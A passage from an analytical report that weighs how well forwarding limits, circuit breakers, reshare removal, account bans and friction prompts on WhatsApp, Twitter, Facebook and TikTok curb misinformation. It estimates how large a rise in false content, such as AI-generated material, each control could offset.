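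The networks also consist entirely of public political groups, whereas most conversations on WhatsApp are private. Melo and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on how far messages can spread, since the real network includes these groups and many more. That is true of the number of people a message could reach, but not clearly true of its speed or the share of users it reaches, because members of political groups full of strangers are probably much keener to forward messages than members of a family chat.

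### What has to happen during the delay

Delaying a message reduces harm only if something else happens before it reaches the audience it would have reached anyway. The simplest possibility is that people lose interest. Suppose a rumour's audience doubles every four hours and people stop sharing it after two days. The audience doubles 12 times, growing from one person to about 4,000. If a forwarding limit makes the spread ten times slower, the audience doubles every 40 hours and reaches only two or three people in that time, so the delay works almost as well as deleting the rumour. But if people keep sharing it for a month, the audience still doubles 18 times under the limit and reaches about 260,000.

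Most of the Brazilian and Indian images vanished within two days, but about 20% of shares came more than a week after an image first appeared. A forwarding limit would help most against falsehoods tied to the day's news and least against those that stay interesting, such as rumours about kidnappers or vaccines.

A false story that could keep people from voting also stops being a danger once the polls close. The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly appeared days before the vote. If it had spread by forwarding, a tenfold slowdown would have pushed most of its views past polling day.

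Corrections could also arrive during the delay, but the evidence is discouraging. Garimella and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which group members challenged a false claim, and items that fact-checkers had already debunked kept reappearing. The limits also apply to fact-checks that people forward from group to group.

Finally, Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp could switch off forwarding for an item while many users have seen it but not yet shared it, a point the simulation reached after around 50 rounds. They also propose temporarily restricting suspect accounts, especially during elections. Both require WhatsApp to know which items or accounts are suspect, which is difficult when it can't read the messages. It may also have little time to act. When the researchers converted rounds into minutes using the gaps between real posts in India, where much of the posting looked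 automated, the message reached 60% of users within 200 minutes, even with a forwarding limit of five.

### Copies that escape the limit

Fact-checkers in Brazil saw people evade WhatsApp's controls almost immediately. Poynter reported in 2018 that users were resending forwarded pictures and videos as if they were originals, which removed the "forwarded" label.

*Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and concluded that users can easily get around the limits. Among duplicates of media that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", 59% lacked the label. Evasion doesn't explain all of these cases, because WhatsApp counts forwards separately for each copy. If ten people independently post the same video, each copy starts from zero. Whatever the reason a copy lacks the label, the one-chat limit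 doesn't apply to it.

This gives a better estimate of the break-even volume. Let u be the share of an item's copies that carry the label once the limit is in force. If the limit cut labelled copies by 70% and left the others alone, there were u/0.3 labelled copies beforehand for every u that remain. The break-even volume is therefore

(1 − u) + u/0.3.

The break-even volume is 3.3 if every copy carries the label and about 2 if 41% do, as in the Brazilian groups. In Liu, Rahimian and Garimella's Indian data, only about 6% of all forwarded messages had a count of five or more, which gives about 1.15. These figures are rough because they combine a worldwide measurement from 2020 with later samples from two countries, and they treat messages as if they were views. They are also too high if the limit caused people to post more unlabelled copies. For falsehoods that have already gone viral, around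 2 seems more realistic than 3.3.

For items that never go viral, u is zero and the one-chat limit offsets no growth. If an operator made a separate version of a false claim for each group, every version would start with a forwarding count of zero. The five-chat limit would still apply to people who forward those versions, but not to the operator who posts them.

Bulk senders don't depend on forwarding. In 2019 users could send a message to a broadcast list of up to 256 contacts. Poynter (2019) recounts a Brazilian newspaper's report that companies favouring Jair Bolsonaro spent millions of dollars on mass WhatsApp messages against his opponent in the 2018 election. In 2024 Mozilla asked WhatsApp to restrict broadcasts and Communities around elections, since both let people message hundreds of others at once, according to Engadget's *Mozilla urges WhatsApp to combat misinformation ahead of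 global elections*. In the sharing model, these features raise the starting audience, s, while a forwarding limit lowers only R.

### Private groups under the limits

Since 2020, researchers have obtained better data on private groups by asking users to donate their messages. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella studied more than five million messages from 5,953 groups, donated by 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India. The messages date from October 2023 to June 2024, when both the five-chat and the one-chat limits were in force.

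A professional fact-checker examined 2,019 items labelled "forwarded many times" and classed 401 as misinformation, 111 as hate speech and 116 as propaganda. The researchers couldn't see who had forwarded what to whom, so they inferred each item's likely paths from when it appeared in each group. They then estimated the shape of the whole cascade, assuming they had seen about 2% of the groups involved.

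Liu and colleagues estimated that each group that passed on a piece of misinformation passed it to 3.7 others on average, and that the chain ran for nearly five steps. Viral but harmless items went to 3.5 groups at each step, and messages the fact-checker hadn't examined went to 2.9. Because small differences like these compound, a cascade with the averages for misinformation contains roughly 770 groups, compared with about 530 for harmless viral items and 170 for unexamined messages. They put the audience for harmful viral content at almost five times that of normal content. The comparison with harmless viral items is fairer, because the fact-checker only looked for harm among items that had already spread widely. In that comparison, the misinformation cascade is less than twice as large.

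The estimated chain lengths are weak evidence that the one-chat limit works. The chains seem to end at about five steps, just where the limit begins, but the estimate is 4.5 steps even for the unexamined messages, few of which would have reached the limit. The method also overestimated the length of short chains by 17% to 25% when the researchers tested it on simulated cascades. The five-step estimate may therefore reflect the method more than how messages spread on WhatsApp.

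The study shows that harmful messages can still reach large audiences under forwarding limits. It can't show how much larger those audiences would have been without the limits, because nobody collected similar data from private groups before 2018.

### Does seeing less change what people believe?

Even a forwarding limit that greatly reduces exposure helps only if that exposure would have caused harm. Two sets of field experiments have tested this by paying people to see less content on WhatsApp.

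*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 700 users in Brazil, recruited before the 2022 presidential election. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group turned off automatic downloads of images, video and audio and agreed not to open any, and the researchers monitored compliance. A few days after the vote, all participants read eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had seen each one before and whether they believed it.

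The people who had avoided media recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations. They also recalled less true news, though the drop was smaller. On average, they were no better at telling true from false, and no less polarised. But those who usually received political content on WhatsApp several times a day got better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely received any got worse.

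*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports the researchers' larger follow-up in India, South Africa and Brazil during the 2024 elections. For four weeks, participants either avoided media or cut their time on WhatsApp to a few minutes a day. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) gives the final sample as 2,220 people. Participants saw less misinformation and less uncivil argument, but also less political news. Their political attitudes and ability to judge headlines didn't change, but they reported feeling better.

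These experiments don't test forwarding limits directly. Each participant saw less while their friends and relatives carried on as before, so the results don't show what happens when a whole community stops hearing a rumour. The effect on recall also can't be converted into a break-even volume, because it is measured in standard deviations, not as a percentage cut in views.

They do provide evidence about k, the harm that each view adds. If seeing fewer rumours for a few weeks leaves beliefs unchanged, the average view probably does little political harm in that time. This weakens the case for forwarding limits and the case for generation controls on the same material equally. It mainly supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's view that people overrate the danger of misinformation.

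An average over several hundred voters is also a poor measure of the harm that led WhatsApp to act in 2018. A rumour about kidnappers can get someone killed if a few dozen people in one village briefly believe it, even if it changes almost no one else's beliefs.

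## What do circuit breakers and limits on resharing achieve on public platforms?

Unlike WhatsApp, Facebook and X can read the posts on their services, so they can identify false stories, slow or delete them, and ban accounts that keep spreading them. The most complete estimates of what these controls could achieve come from a model of Twitter (now X) during the 2020 US election. Facebook and Twitter used several of the controls around that election, so there is some real evidence to compare with the model's estimates.

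### A model of 454 viral events

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) started with 1.04 billion election-related posts that the researchers collected from Twitter between September 1 and December 15, 2020. Dozens of analysts had tracked false or misleading stories as they appeared, such as the claim that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen made it invalid. The researchers wrote search terms for 430 stories and found 23 million matching posts. They then looked for *events*, bursts of at least an hour in which posting about a story rose quickly and died away. After excluding events that their model wasn't suited to, they had 454 events containing about 10.5 million posts.

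The model divides each event into five-minute intervals and predicts the posts in each one from the audience of earlier posts:

E[yₜ] = exp(α + β·vₜ₋₁)

vₜ = δ·e^(−λt)·vₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₁

xₜ₋₁ = log(F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

- yₜ is the number of posts in interval t, counting tweets, retweets, quote tweets and replies. E[yₜ] is its expected value.
- vₜ is virality, meaning how visible the story is on Twitter at that moment.
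- α sets the background rate of posting, and β sets how strongly virality raises it.
- F₁ to Fₙ are the follower counts of the n accounts that posted in interval t − 1, so xₜ₋₁ is the logarithm of their combined audience.
- δ is the basic fraction of virality that carries over from one interval to the next. λ makes that fraction shrink as the event gets older, because people have already seen the story or moved on to another.

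When an account with many followers posts, virality rises, which brings more posts, and each one adds another account's followers. This is a branching process, like the simple sharing model with its reproduction number R, but the growth rate changes every five minutes and depends on who posts.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated the parameters α, β, δ and λ separately for each event. They then simulated each event from its first five minutes onward, drawing follower counts from accounts that had actually posted at that point. The simulations produced about 10.8 million posts in total, close to the 10.4 million in the data.

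To test a control, they changed one part of the model and compared the total number of posts over 500 runs:

- Deletion sets yₜ to zero after a chosen delay.
- A virality circuit breaker multiplies virality by a constant, such as 0.9, at every interval after a chosen delay.
- A friction prompt that cuts sharing by a fraction η multiplies every follower count by 1 − η.
- A ban takes particular accounts out of the simulation. Under a three-strikes rule, an account disappears from all events after it has posted about three different false stories.

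The last column below gives the break-even volume, 1/(1 − r), on the assumption that views fall by the same share as posts.

| Simulated control | Cut in posts | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every post on the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 16 |
| Delete every post on the story after four hours | 55.6% | 2.3 |
| Circuit breaker: 10% less virality after four hours | 45.3% | 1.8 |
| Prompts that cut sharing by 10% | 26.4% | 1.4 |
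| Prompts that cut sharing by 20% | 40.3% | 1.7 |
| Three strikes, verified accounts only | 12.7% | 1.1 |
| Modest combination | 53.3% | 2.1 |
| Aggressive combination | 63.0% | 2.7 |

Only deletion within half an hour could offset a large rise in the number of false stories. Every other measure fails by the time that number has tripled.

### What the simulated controls assume

The deletion figures mostly reflect how fast events grow. In the model, deletion stops all later posts, so a 93.8% cut from deleting after 30 minutes means that only about 6% of posts appear in the first half hour. About 44% appear within four hours.

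The 10% circuit breaker has a much larger effect than a 10% cut in audience, because the model calculates virality from the logarithm of the audience. If accounts with a combined million followers post in one interval, x is about 13.8. Cutting x by 10% gives 12.4, the logarithm of about 250,000. This has the same effect as hiding the posts from three quarters of those followers, and a larger effect if virality has built up from earlier intervals. The breaker also applies again every five minutes. A 10% friction prompt only reduces the million followers to 900,000.

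The results fit this reading. At four hours, about 55.6% of posts are still to come, and the breaker prevents 45.3% of all posts, or roughly four fifths of those remaining. A platform would have to throttle a story quite severely to get that result.

The modest combination applies a circuit breaker to 5% of content after two hours and deletes a fifth of that content after four hours. It also adds prompts that cut sharing by 10% and keeps the bans that Twitter had imposed by early 2021. A three-strikes rule applies to verified accounts and to accounts with more than 100,000 followers. The aggressive version covers 10% of content with a circuit breaker twice as strong, halves the response times, doubles the effect of the prompts and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000.

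Even if the circuit breakers stopped every post they applied to, they could cut the total by only about 5% in the modest version and 10% in the aggressive one. Most of the reduction must therefore come from prompts and bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that prompts can have an effect much larger than 20%. A three-strikes rule on its own has a pronounced effect only when it covers accounts with as few as about 10,000 followers, and the researchers estimate that effective banning would mean removing tens of thousands of users.

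Coverage matters at least as much as speed. If a platform acted on only a fifth of events, and these were of average size, deletion after 30 minutes would cut total posts by about 19%, for a break-even volume of 1.2. Instant deletion would raise it only to 1.25. In general, a control that covers a share q of the harmful material can't have a break-even volume above 1/(1 − q), however well it works on that share.

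The model also fixes the number of false stories at the level people produced in the autumn of 2020. Unrestricted generation would change that number, and therefore q. Suppose there are 100 stories and the staff can check and delete 20 of them within half an hour. The other 80 spread freely. If AI raises the number of stories to 119 and the staff can still handle only 20, then 99 spread freely and almost all of the gain is lost. More staff or better automatic detection would help. Prompts avoid the problem if the platform shows them before every share, because nobody has to decide which stories are false.

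The effect is harder to predict if AI produces many versions of one story instead of many different stories. The simulated platform deletes everything that matches a story's search terms, so a thousand versions would count as one story and disappear together. A real platform would have to recognise each version. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call their assumptions about detection and fact-checking generous, and note that many false stories contain some truth or take expert work to refute.

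Other features of the model could bias the results in either direction. Twitter may already have been using some of the controls, in which case the figures estimate the effect of using them more. In the model, a story's audience is the followers of whoever posts about it, which fits Twitter in 2020 better than a feed like TikTok's. The model also leaves out the false claims about Dominion voting machines, which people discussed heavily for long periods. The researchers thought their model would probably fail for a story with that much news coverage, so the estimates don't apply to some of the largest falsehoods.

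Nobody has tested the combinations on a real platform. The researchers say a proper test would require Twitter to apply their policies in some places and not others.

### Taking reshares out of Facebook feeds

In 2020 Facebook allowed an experiment with a much blunter control. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, randomly assigned consenting American users to either feeds with no reshares or their ordinary feeds for three months around the election. Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023) puts the number of users at about 23,000.

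Removing reshares greatly reduced how much political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. The share from untrustworthy sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). This cut of about 60% puts the break-even volume at about 2.5. Participants without reshares also spent about 5% less time on Facebook, which would raise the break-even volume slightly.

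Reshares made up only about a quarter of the posts in people's feeds, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* Untrustworthy news evidently relied on resharing much more than most posts did. This supports the idea that falsehoods have a higher R than other content, and it favors controls on resharing. But even a complete ban, the strongest such control, could offset only a two- or threefold rise in volume. Forwarding limits and prompts leave most resharing in place.

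The ban also removed a lot of reliable news. Participants whose feeds had no reshares knew less about current events, although Guess and colleagues weren't sure whether this would hold for all Facebook users.

A ban on resharing for everyone might work better or worse than it did in the experiment. People without a share button could copy and paste posts, just as WhatsApp users resend pictures to remove the "forwarded" label. But posters who could no longer go viral might make less of this material. The participants were also unusually heavy users, and those with ordinary feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user.

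### Facebook's emergency measures

While that experiment was running, Facebook was changing its ordinary feed too. It had prepared 63 emergency measures for the election, which it called "break the glass." The company refused to give outside researchers the details, so González-Bailón and colleagues compiled a timeline from a leaked congressional memo, press reports and a book.

On October 9 Facebook switched on a measure it called a "virality circuit breaker", which slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites that might contain misinformation. On October 15 it limited each user to 100 group invitations, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. On November 5, two days after the vote, it began demoting posts that contained phrases about voter fraud and posts by people who had recently shared several false items. It also reduced the distribution of posts that were spreading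 through long chains of reshares. Facebook withdrew many of the measures between November 30 and December 10, then restored some of them on January 6, 2021, as rioters entered the US Capitol.

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) tracked false posts over this period in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*. Their data cover every post that American adults reshared at least once between July 1, 2020 and February 1, 2021, about a billion posts. Facebook recorded which post each user had clicked to reshare and how many views each cascade of reshares received, so the researchers had to infer much less than those who had studied Twitter earlier. They counted a post as misinformation if Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated it, or matching content, false. About 114,000 of the cascades with at least 100 reshares met this definition.

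Daily views of these large false cascades fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before election day. The number of these cascades fell by about 90% between July 1 and December 1, while large cascades of all kinds fell by about 30%. If moderation caused the whole difference, false posts would have had to increase about sevenfold to cancel its effect.

But the decline began three months before the circuit breaker, so the emergency measures can't explain all of it. González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook was probably tightening its moderation generally as the election approached, and that the emergency measures accelerated the decline. They stress that their data can't prove this. Their main argument is that people don't usually lose interest in political falsehoods just before a presidential election. They also note that the number of large false cascades rose about tenfold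 in December, when Facebook withdrew the measures, even though the election was over.

The average size of the cascades changed less than their number.

| Period | Emergency measures | Average reshares, large false cascades | Average reshares, all large cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 to October 8 | Few | 770 | 951 |
| October 9 to December 10 | Many | 495 | 928 |
| December 11 to 31 | Few | 572 | 885 |
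| January 2021 | Many | 534 | 798 |

The fall from 770 to 495 is 36%, and its timing fits the measures better than the timing of the decline in numbers does. But dozens of measures started and stopped at different times, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much the circuit breaker contributed.

The breaker also acted only on links, and most posts by ordinary users contain none. It would not have applied to a video uploaded directly to Facebook, as the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly appears to have been.

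The day after the election is the closest these data come to a test of rising volume. Views of false posts jumped even though many of the measures were in force. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that either the measures didn't suit the falsehoods then circulating or enforcement couldn't keep up with a surge in supply. If the second explanation is right, controls that had brought views close to zero stopped working when people produced more falsehoods, and unrestricted generation could cause the same problem. Views fell again later in November, so Facebook did eventually catch up.

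### How false posts travelled

On Facebook, false posts relied more than other posts on chains of people resharing them. Most large cascades of reshares started from Pages, which celebrities, politicians and news outlets use to reach unlimited numbers of followers. But ordinary users, who can have at most 5,000 friends, started 89% of the large false cascades. False cascades grew more slowly than other cascades of the same size and passed through longer chains of reshares. This contradicts the well-known finding that false news travels faster on Twitter.

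González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's rules probably caused the pattern. The company reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly posted falsehoods, but didn't extend the policy to individual users until 2021. Penalising Pages made sense because they had the large audiences, but a small minority of committed users kept false posts spreading from friend to friend. Limits on resharing are relatively well suited to long, slow chains, since each step is another chance to stop the post and there is more time to act.

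The same data show the most that a circuit breaker could achieve if it waits for a post to become popular. Only 1.2% of reshared posts reached 100 reshares, but these received 54.5% of all views of reshared posts. A breaker that completely stopped each post at 100 reshares could therefore have prevented at most 54.5% of those views, which gives a break-even volume of 2.2. It would have prevented fewer in practice, because each post had already collected views before it reached 100 reshares. This calculation covers posts of all kinds, and the figure for false posts may differ.

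### A smaller estimate of the same measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect. They used another Meta dataset, which counts views of news links, and sorted more than a thousand news sources by their ratings for factual accuracy. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election, which gives a break-even volume of about 1.3.

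This doesn't directly conflict with the near disappearance of false posts before the vote. Bagchi and colleagues measured everything that unreliable outlets published, much of which may have been true, and compared the weeks after election day with the weeks before. González-Bailón and colleagues measured individual posts that fact-checkers had rated false, starting in July. A platform can presumably do more against posts that have already been fact-checked than against unreliable sources in general. But most falsehoods never reach a fact-checker, so the 24% may be closer to the effect on falsehoods overall. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in false election claims may have hidden part of the effect.

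Bagchi and colleagues made their estimate to criticise a companion experiment, in which Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's normal feed with a chronological one. That experiment found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the normal feed contained unusually little of this content at the time because of the emergency measures. The same problem may affect the reshare experiment, since the measures also applied to its participants with ordinary feeds.

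### Keeping the controls switched on

In late 2020 Facebook could evidently reduce the spread of false posts, but it didn't do so reliably or for long. From early November until mid-January, 3,100 highly viral posts got through because of a failure in the system that was supposed to delete or restrict high-profile posts that broke the rules. In December Facebook switched off three measures by mistake and decided not to switch them back on, partly because the mistake was "not likely to be obvious". According to Bagchi and colleagues, some Facebook employees say the company ended the emergency measures because it wanted to grow.

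Facebook later reduced the visibility of news for much longer. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations with posts by 21 pages that don't publish news. User reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. Reactions to low-quality news sources fell the most. The researchers rule out a fall in the supply of news, Facebook's user base or interest in news as explanations for the decline.

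If views fell as much as reactions, this demotion had a break-even volume of about 4.5, higher than either of Bak-Coleman's combinations. It could be that large because Facebook demoted news in general and didn't need to identify false stories, so accurate reporting lost most of its audience too. In 2025 Facebook reversed the policy, and reactions to news rose again, especially to low-quality sources. A developer who had released an open-weight model in 2024 because Facebook was suppressing this material couldn't have withdrawn the model when Facebook stopped.

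### Removing accounts

After the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter banned Donald Trump's account and about 70,000 others. McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied the effect on a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterwards.

Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* reports that 1,361 of the 599,686 panel members were banned. These accounts made up about 0.2% of the panel and had shared 24% of its misinformation. If everyone else had carried on as before, removing them would have given a break-even volume of 1.3. If the remaining users reshared other material instead, as in the simulation by Verdolotti and colleagues, the figure would be closer to 1.25. The followers of banned accounts may also have had less misinformation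 to pass on, which would raise the figure again.

The bans came just after a riot and just before a change of president. Both could have changed what people posted, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the bans caused.

Later work is less encouraging. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* looks at vaccine content in several political communities on Twitter. After the bans, the odds that a piece of this content came from the community that included Trump's account were 86% lower than earlier data predicted, but part of this fall later reversed. The researchers also warn against judging the bans by that community alone. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* points out that banned users can move to less regulated platforms and meet more radical content there. A fall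 on Twitter may therefore overstate the fall in total exposure.

Bans may work better against automated accounts than against people. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, examined a decade of Twitter's attempts to remove, demote or label health misinformation. Most had lasting effects on automated accounts, but perhaps none on human ones. Such measures might therefore help against floods of AI content, which an operator would probably post through automated accounts. However, the data predate Twitter's 2023 name change, and bots then were easier to spot than the AI personas that Schroeder and colleagues expect.

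### Exposure and belief

All these results concern what people saw or posted. The effects on what people believed were much smaller, and mostly too small to detect.

In the reshare experiment, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarisation or on any measure of individual political attitudes. Iyer adds that the experiment had no detectable effect on how accurate participants thought factual claims were, or on whether they thought the election was legitimate. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment from the same project, in which 23,377 users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics. Their belief in false claims didn't measurably change, nor did seven other attitudes. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) found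 that exposure to such sources was concentrated and also had no effect on attitudes.

Evidence from outside this project is more mixed, as *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* explains, but much of it also suggests modest effects.

These are good reasons to think that the amount of political misinformation on Facebook in 2020 did little to change the average user's mind within a few months. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a large increase. The reshare experiment reduced an already small quantity of untrustworthy news. If the supply grew tenfold and the new items competed for space on equal terms, the untrustworthy share of a feed would rise from 6.2% to about 40%. Limited demand might prevent such a rise, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect, but none of these experiments tested an increase in supply like that.

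Surveys of belief also don't measure the harm that comes from organising people who are already convinced. On November 4, 2020, activists started a Facebook group called Stop the Steal to dispute the election result. Facebook deleted it the next day, when it had more than 360,000 members. Copies appeared immediately, and at one point nearly all of the fastest-growing political groups on Facebook were copies. By the end of November the company had acted against only 43 of them.

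## Do prompts that ask people to pause reduce sharing?

A platform can also leave a post alone and try to dissuade the person about to share it. Friction prompts do this in several ways, based on different ideas about why people share things they shouldn't.

- A reminder about accuracy, such as an advert with tips for spotting false news, targets inattention. It assumes that people care about the truth but aren't thinking about it.
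- A read-first prompt asks people to open an article before they share it. It targets haste.
- A warning on a particular item, for example that fact-checkers couldn't confirm it, also targets haste. It may add a social cost, since people look foolish if they share something that carries a warning.
- A delay, an extra click or a small fee makes sharing more work, whatever the person thinks of the item.

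### Reminders about accuracy

Survey experiments suggest that people share false headlines because they aren't paying attention to accuracy. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. For false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share them than rated them accurate. In a second experiment, some participants first judged the accuracy of one unrelated headline. This nearly tripled their *discernment*, the difference between the proportion of true headlines they would share and the proportion of false ones.

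The gap was initially very small, so tripling it is less impressive than it sounds. The percentage reduction in sharing is a more useful measure. Across 20 experiments that Pennycook's group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants in total, reminders reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. A later study of more than 34,000 people in 16 countries found a 9.4% reduction. In a separate test, *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that a reminder modestly improved discernment.

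In nearly all of these studies, participants knew they were in an experiment and reported what they would share. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) measured what people actually shared, in one trial on Facebook and another on Twitter.

A team at Meta ran the Facebook trial on 33,043,471 American users in early 2023. Over three weeks, a randomly chosen group saw reminders about accuracy in place of an average of 3.2 ordinary adverts each. In the hour after the first reminder, the number of people who shared any misinformation was 1.8% lower than in the control group. In the week before the trial, 93.5% of users had shared no misinformation. Among those who had, the reduction was 2.6%. The reminders didn't significantly change how many other posts people shared.

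Over the full three weeks, the researchers found no significant effect on how much misinformation people shared. They could have missed a small effect because sharing over that period varies a lot from person to person, but there is no evidence that three reminders had a lasting effect.

Academics ran the Twitter trial on 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, tweets about the "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian anti-vaccination protest. For eight to 22 days, the campaign showed users about three reminders a day, drawn from 50 video adverts so that people wouldn't learn to ignore them. The group chosen to receive reminders shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of the reminder group saw any of the adverts, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. The effect didn't fade during the campaign.

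The figure of 75,763 leaves out a fourth Twitter experiment, which had 81,290 users, more than the other three combined. These users had shared low-quality links in the past but not recently, and the reminders had no detectable effect on them. When all four experiments are pooled, the reduction is below 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues reasonably respond that a reminder can't stop people from sharing misinformation they weren't going to share anyway. This means a platform has to aim the reminders at users who are likely to share misinformation.

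A platform also has to keep showing the prompts, because the researchers think the effect of one reminder probably doesn't last much beyond the browsing session. The Prosocial Design Network (2025), which reviews design changes that platforms could make, rates the evidence for accuracy prompts as "convincing" and puts the reduction at about 6%. That is the figure for Twitter users who saw the adverts, and it is at the top of the range from these trials.

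Better fakes may weaken even this effect. Lin and colleagues note that reminders reduce sharing only to the extent that people already think the item is inaccurate. A reminder could work well against a blurry picture of an explosion, but someone who took the fake Connolly bulletin for a real RTÉ broadcast might think about accuracy, decide that RTÉ is reliable, and share the clip.

### Warnings at the moment of sharing

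A warning that interrupts people as they press "share" is much harder to miss than an advert. The reported effects are also larger, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

TikTok tested a warning on videos that fact-checkers had examined but couldn't confirm. A banner labeled the content unverified, and anyone who tried to share the video had to choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". According to Hernandez, a TikTok product manager, the rate at which viewers shared these videos fell by 24%, and likes fell by 7%. The head of Irrational Labs, the consultancy that helped design the prompt, told Gizmodo that misinformation often puts people in an emotional "hot state" in which they react on impulse, and that a warning makes them more deliberate.

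A 24% cut gives a break-even volume of about 1.3, but only for the videos that get a warning. If fact-checkers reached one in ten false videos, and these were of average popularity, shares of false videos would fall by 2.4% overall. TikTok did not report the sample size or duration. Irrational Labs' *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* confirms that there was a control group, but is limited to what the firm may legally share.

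Facebook researchers tested a similar interruption on links about COVID-19, whether true or false. Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, report that people abandoned 45.8% of the shares that triggered it. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.5% of cases and otherwise clicked outside the box, so some may have just wanted to close the message. Among people who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points from the first time to the tenth, although it levelled out after about five.

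Views of posts that fact-checkers had confirmed as misinformation fell by 5.25%, and by 12.9% for health links. These figures are unusually useful because they measure exposure and not just clicks. They give break-even volumes of about 1.06 and 1.15. The reductions may be underestimates because the test compared people who got the prompt with people who didn't, but when someone abandons a share, the views it prevents are mostly those of friends, who could be in either group. The researchers don't report how many people took part.

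Twitter tested a prompt at an earlier stage, before people posted a reply that its software classed as offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week randomised trial with 219,052 users, in which those who got the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies. Twitter employed all three researchers and paid for the work. Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37% had become less offensive and 3% more offensive, while others only had asterisks added to the swear words.

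Offensive replies are a different problem from false news, but the trial is relevant to harms that don't need an audience. A prompt before posting, like an email filter, can stop an abusive message from reaching its target, though it doesn't do so very often.

### Extra steps

Some prompts add work to sharing without warning people about the content. On October 20, 2020, Twitter changed its retweet button to invite people to add a comment. The company hoped this would make them think and would slow the spread of misinformation before the presidential election.

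*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) examined more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets from before and after the change. Retweets fell by over 15% on average, which gives a break-even volume of about 1.2. But they fell no more for outlets with poor records of accuracy than for reliable ones, and possibly less. The drop was around 20% for liberal outlets and only 5% for conservative ones, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. Ershov and Morales found a similar pattern in retweets of college football teams, which suggests that the difference had little to do with political content. Twitter changed the button for everyone, so this wasn't a randomised trial, although the researchers ruled out several other explanations.

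Twitter's read-first prompt appeared when somebody tried to retweet an article they hadn't opened. According to company figures in TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*, people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and 33% more people opened an article before retweeting it. Twitter said that some people then decided not to retweet, but it didn't say how many, so we can't calculate a break-even volume. The prompt also wouldn't help with a fake video, because people who share one have usually watched it already.

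The best comparison of different prompts comes from an experiment during the 2022 midterm campaign. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (2023), Guriev, Henry and colleagues showed 3,501 American Twitter users two true and two false political tweets, then asked whether they wanted to retweet one. Anyone who said yes went to Twitter to confirm the retweet. The break-even volumes below assume that exposure falls as much as sharing does.

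| What happened before the decision | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 30% | |
| One extra click to confirm | 24.4% | No change | 1.1 |
| A warning that a lot of false news is circulating | 16.5% | 38.1% | 1.7 |
| An offer of a fact-check of the false tweets | 14.4% | 22.2% | 1.9 |
| A request to rate each tweet's accuracy and political slant | 13.9% | No change | 2.0 |

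The general warning did best overall because it also increased the sharing of true tweets. But these effects are far larger than those on Facebook or Twitter, and a platform probably couldn't reproduce them. Participants had agreed to take part, looked at only four tweets and saw the prompt once, just before deciding whether to share. On a real feed, people scroll past reminders and get used to warnings.

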